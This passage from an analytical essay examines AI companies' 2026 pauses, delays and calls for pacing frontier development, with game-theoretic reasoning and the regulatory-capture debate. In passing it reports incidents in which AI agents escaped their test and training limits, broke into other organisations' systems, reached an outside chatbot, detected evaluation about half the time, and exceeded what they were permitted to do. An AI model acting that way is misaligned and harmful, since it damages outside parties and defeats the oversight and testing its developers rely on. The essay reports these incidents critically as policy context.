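If higher stakes drive rivals to race, we would expect this growth, but the figures include ordinary cloud services, and a company may need more computing power just to serve its customers. The four companies also made most of these plans before the alarms of the summer. The spending matters more for its effect on what came later, because a pause is harder to afford when a company has to pay for an expensive data centre whether or not anyone is training a model there.

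### The summer of 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in the spring. In June, its CEO, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing very quickly while political institutions barely moved. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models.

That month the American government did something similar without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Neither case shows what the companies would have chosen without government pressure,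 but developers learned from both that the government could stop a release when it wanted to.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the automation of AI research that 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed in July, warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It also warned that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, so that slowing down would be an option, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

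The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* puts the later total at more than 1,300, from every leading American developer. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter from their official accounts, and on the same day Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Signing was easy, especially with so much company. But in a trust dilemma it helps if each side knows that the others are frightened too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another American developer, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give everyone time, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

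In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits their developers had set for tests and training and broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have been matching OpenAI's pause, or it might have stopped anyway because of its own incidents.

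80,000 Hours calls OpenAI's pause expensive, admirable and something AI companies almost never do. It also reports that safety testers then found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and told OpenAI they could not establish whether it was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the hold on the big training run ended.

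### The September call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. In an earlier essay, he had called substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and because the agents in OpenAI's July incident had behaved in ways that alarmed him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

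Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists the three steps he proposed. First, developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to bring authoritarian ones into a global arrangement.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading companies replied within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

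Anthropic committed to much less on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that its only unilateral commitment was to let outsiders watch, not to slow down. Everything else depended on competitors or governments. Cooperation is difficult partly because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Amodei asked for an exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

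The evaluators could still be useful. Amodei wanted them to have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish unwelcome findings. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same remedy for hidden models. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December both companies were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they had trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same obstacle in arms control.

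Amodei supported slowing down only up to a point. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wanted tighter chip controls along with the slowdown. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that this is a contradiction, using the model of Roussel and colleagues. In that model, a laggard that races while the leader pauses will stop only if it comes to see losing control as worse than it had thought, and taking away its chips does not help.

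The model supports part of this criticism. In the model, the laggard pauses only if the harm from lost control is large enough relative to the value of a safe win. With the numbers used earlier for a state that is ahead, doubling its lead raises that threshold from about 3.6 times the value of a safe win to 4.1, so chip controls make a Chinese pause somewhat less likely. But doubling the lead also lowers the leader's threshold from about 1.4 to zero, because a state so far ahead loses little by taking precautions. Amodei's two requests fit together if the aim is an American slowdown that does not depend on China, but they conflict if the aim is for both countries to slow down.

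On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. An auditor can help establish whether a company follows its own rules, but none of these rules prevents the company from building a more capable model.

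### What happened while OpenAI held back

Four days before the accord, OpenAI said it was pausing most other work on its most capable models, including training and testing, after one of its agents reached an outside chatbot during training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

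Shelving the model is weaker evidence of restraint than pausing training, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, and selling it can lose a company customers. The pause is harder to explain as a way to keep customers, since they never see a training run. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure.

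No competitor announced a matching pause at the time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 in early October. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though Zvi Mowshowitz was still waiting for it the following week, in *AI #189*. By late November, Google's Gemini Neon was available and OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

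There is too little evidence to say that the others exploited OpenAI's restraint. Opus 5.5 came out three days before OpenAI announced the September pause. Developers train models for months before releasing them, so that autumn's releases mostly reflect earlier decisions. The releases do show that competitors who agreed with Amodei still put finished models on the market. Outsiders cannot tell whether these competitors trained faster because OpenAI had stopped, since the companies do not publish what they were doing internally.

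These pauses were perhaps also too short to show whether rivals would hold back in response. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm holds back because it sees that its rival has stopped and expects the rival to stay stopped. A competitor that expects OpenAI to resume in a few weeks has little reason to reorganise its own research.

### Two announcements on 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive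 models.

The six-week delay is substantial by Amodei's own figures. He says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's closest competitor is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead. It is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China.

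The staff moves may matter as much as the dates. In the RAND game, a country accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risk. Anthropic instead moved staff into reducing risk, and many of the first to move came from the teams that make its models more capable.

But the delay affects only one stage of development. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, and Anthropic could go on improving the models it already had. These clearly included strong unreleased ones, since on the same day Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Anthropic could also easily make up a six-week delay if the extra security work speeds up later development.

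The legislation Amodei proposes would go further than the delay. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successor.

That wait would limit the speed of self-improvement. Suppose a new generation now takes 120 days. Adding 60 to 90 days would slow the cycle by about 33% to 43%, or by less if the older model could continue the work during the wait. If AI later cut development time to a single day, a company could still produce only about four to six generations a year. The rule would therefore restrain developers most when progress was fastest. It would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, so companies would have a reason to make each improvement larger.

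A few hours later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. Under their proposal, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would define these thresholds partly through perplexity. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that OpenAI asked other developers to make the same commitment.

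OpenAI's leaders argued for common rules much as a game theorist would, writing that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). They also complained of having to make big safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

Their proposal does little to reduce that ignorance. Like Pachocki's earlier version, it sets no initial limit and names nobody to check compliance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal also includes no penalty. It relies on agreement between laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's only new concession on 30 November was the commercially sensitive scores it had begun to publish.

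### Who paid, and who followed

The steps of 2026 that involved some sacrifice can be set beside what competitors did:

| Step | What the company gave up | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Two weeks of one kind of training, and time on its largest planned run | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| **Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators** | Some secrecy | OpenAI made the same promise within hours |
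| **OpenAI's September pause** | Time on its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic and Google kept releasing models |
| **Anthropic's November delay** | At least six weeks of pre-training, and the work of more than 100 staff | Too early to tell |

Developers were quickest to admit evaluators, a step that does not slow a company down much. Refusing might also have looked bad once a rival had agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies furthest ahead, bore most of the burden of restraint. This fits the finding of Roussel and colleagues that a leader has more reason to pause than a laggard. But the pattern could partly reflect what journalists cover, since a slowdown by a developer that was behind might have attracted less attention.

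Anthropic's delay is the best test so far of how competitors respond, because the company disclosed it while it was under way and said when it would end. If OpenAI or Google delayed a training run before January, that would be evidence of a trust dilemma, whereas if they sped up, a prisoner's dilemma would look more likely. No change in their plans would reveal little about which dilemma applies, since a competitor may reasonably judge that a six-week delay doesn't warrant a response.

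### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI and now co-chair of his science and technology council, thinks the companies are using fear to get rules that protect them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which takes his side. In August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the government offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win if the United States set one up.

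Sacks responded to Amodei's first essay by writing that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, and that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability, which lets people sue for harm, than through a system of approvals.

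After the second essay, he made the economic argument more specific, saying that audits and tests are fixed costs. A large laboratory with one family of models can absorb them, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on each model, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

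Legislators could avoid this by regulating only the most capable models. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. A law would have to cover small models to address that danger, but covering them would give the large companies the advantage Sacks describes.

Amodei accepts legal liability for AI companies but does not think it is enough. He wants it to stay in force alongside regulation, and says complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. It makes sense to have both, because courts act after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

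The charge is hard to test because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma and a company trying to exclude competitors would both ask for a rule that binds everyone. A company can also have both motives. Sacks's dare distinguishes them better than anything else in the dispute, since a company that only wanted to exclude competitors would have little reason to slow down first.

By that test, Anthropic's delay counts against Sacks's charge. So do the powers that Amodei would give regulators, because they could stop Anthropic's own training runs. The evidence is not conclusive, since Anthropic might find a six-week delay worthwhile if it helped the company be taken seriously in Washington. But Sacks had asked for voluntary restraint as proof of sincerity, and he repeated the charge after Anthropic's delay.

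Sceptics can cite Anthropic's November sale of shares to the public as another motive. Infobae cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions readers who took the September essay for marketing because they thought investors like to hear that a product is almost too powerful.

But investors also pay for growth, and a company gives them a reason to pay less when it promises to slow down and invites regulators to block its models. The flotation fits Sacks's theory better than the marketing theory, because rules that kept out competitors would make the shares more valuable for years. OpenAI postponed its own flotation until after 2026. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private, though it may have had other reasons to wait.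 Outside shareholders could make the next pause harder, because they would share the loss without having chosen to pause.

### Why in 2026

The incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. One began within weeks of the July break-in, and the other within days of the agent's escape in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, makes the same connection. Tan predicted that an accident short of disaster would not be decisive without new rules, and OpenAI was indeed releasing stronger models again by November. But his model includes only a single decision to deploy, so it cannot represent the series of short interruptions that the incidents caused.

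Anthropic's delay fits this explanation less well. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. He had also asked in June, before OpenAI's July incident, for powers to block models. By then he had revised his view of how fast AI would improve. The employees' letter, too, was about automated research rather than rogue agents. This is some evidence that higher stakes lead rivals to cooperate, because people who came to expect more powerful AI asked for restraint and one company then practised a little of it. The evidence comes mostly from what those people wrote about their own motives.

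Politics may explain the timing of the September statements. Berkowitz notes that they came 51 days before the midterm elections, as legislators were discovering that voters wanted a crackdown and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Supporting moderate rules might have been the best way to avoid harsh ones. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled agents over the summer. The political explanation is weaker for Anthropic's delay, which the company announced after the elections. Congress had still not passed a new law by then, eleven weeks after the first essay.

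Concern for their reputation, particularly with employees, could have influenced the companies in both September and November. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the danger to humanity. Shortly before the announcements of 30 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei says he asks recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices.

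If careful companies attract better researchers, some restraint helps a company compete, and its competitors will copy it without a treaty. That would help explain why OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators so quickly. But this advantage would not be enough to sustain a long pause, because researchers who joined to build the most capable models might leave for a competitor that was still building them.
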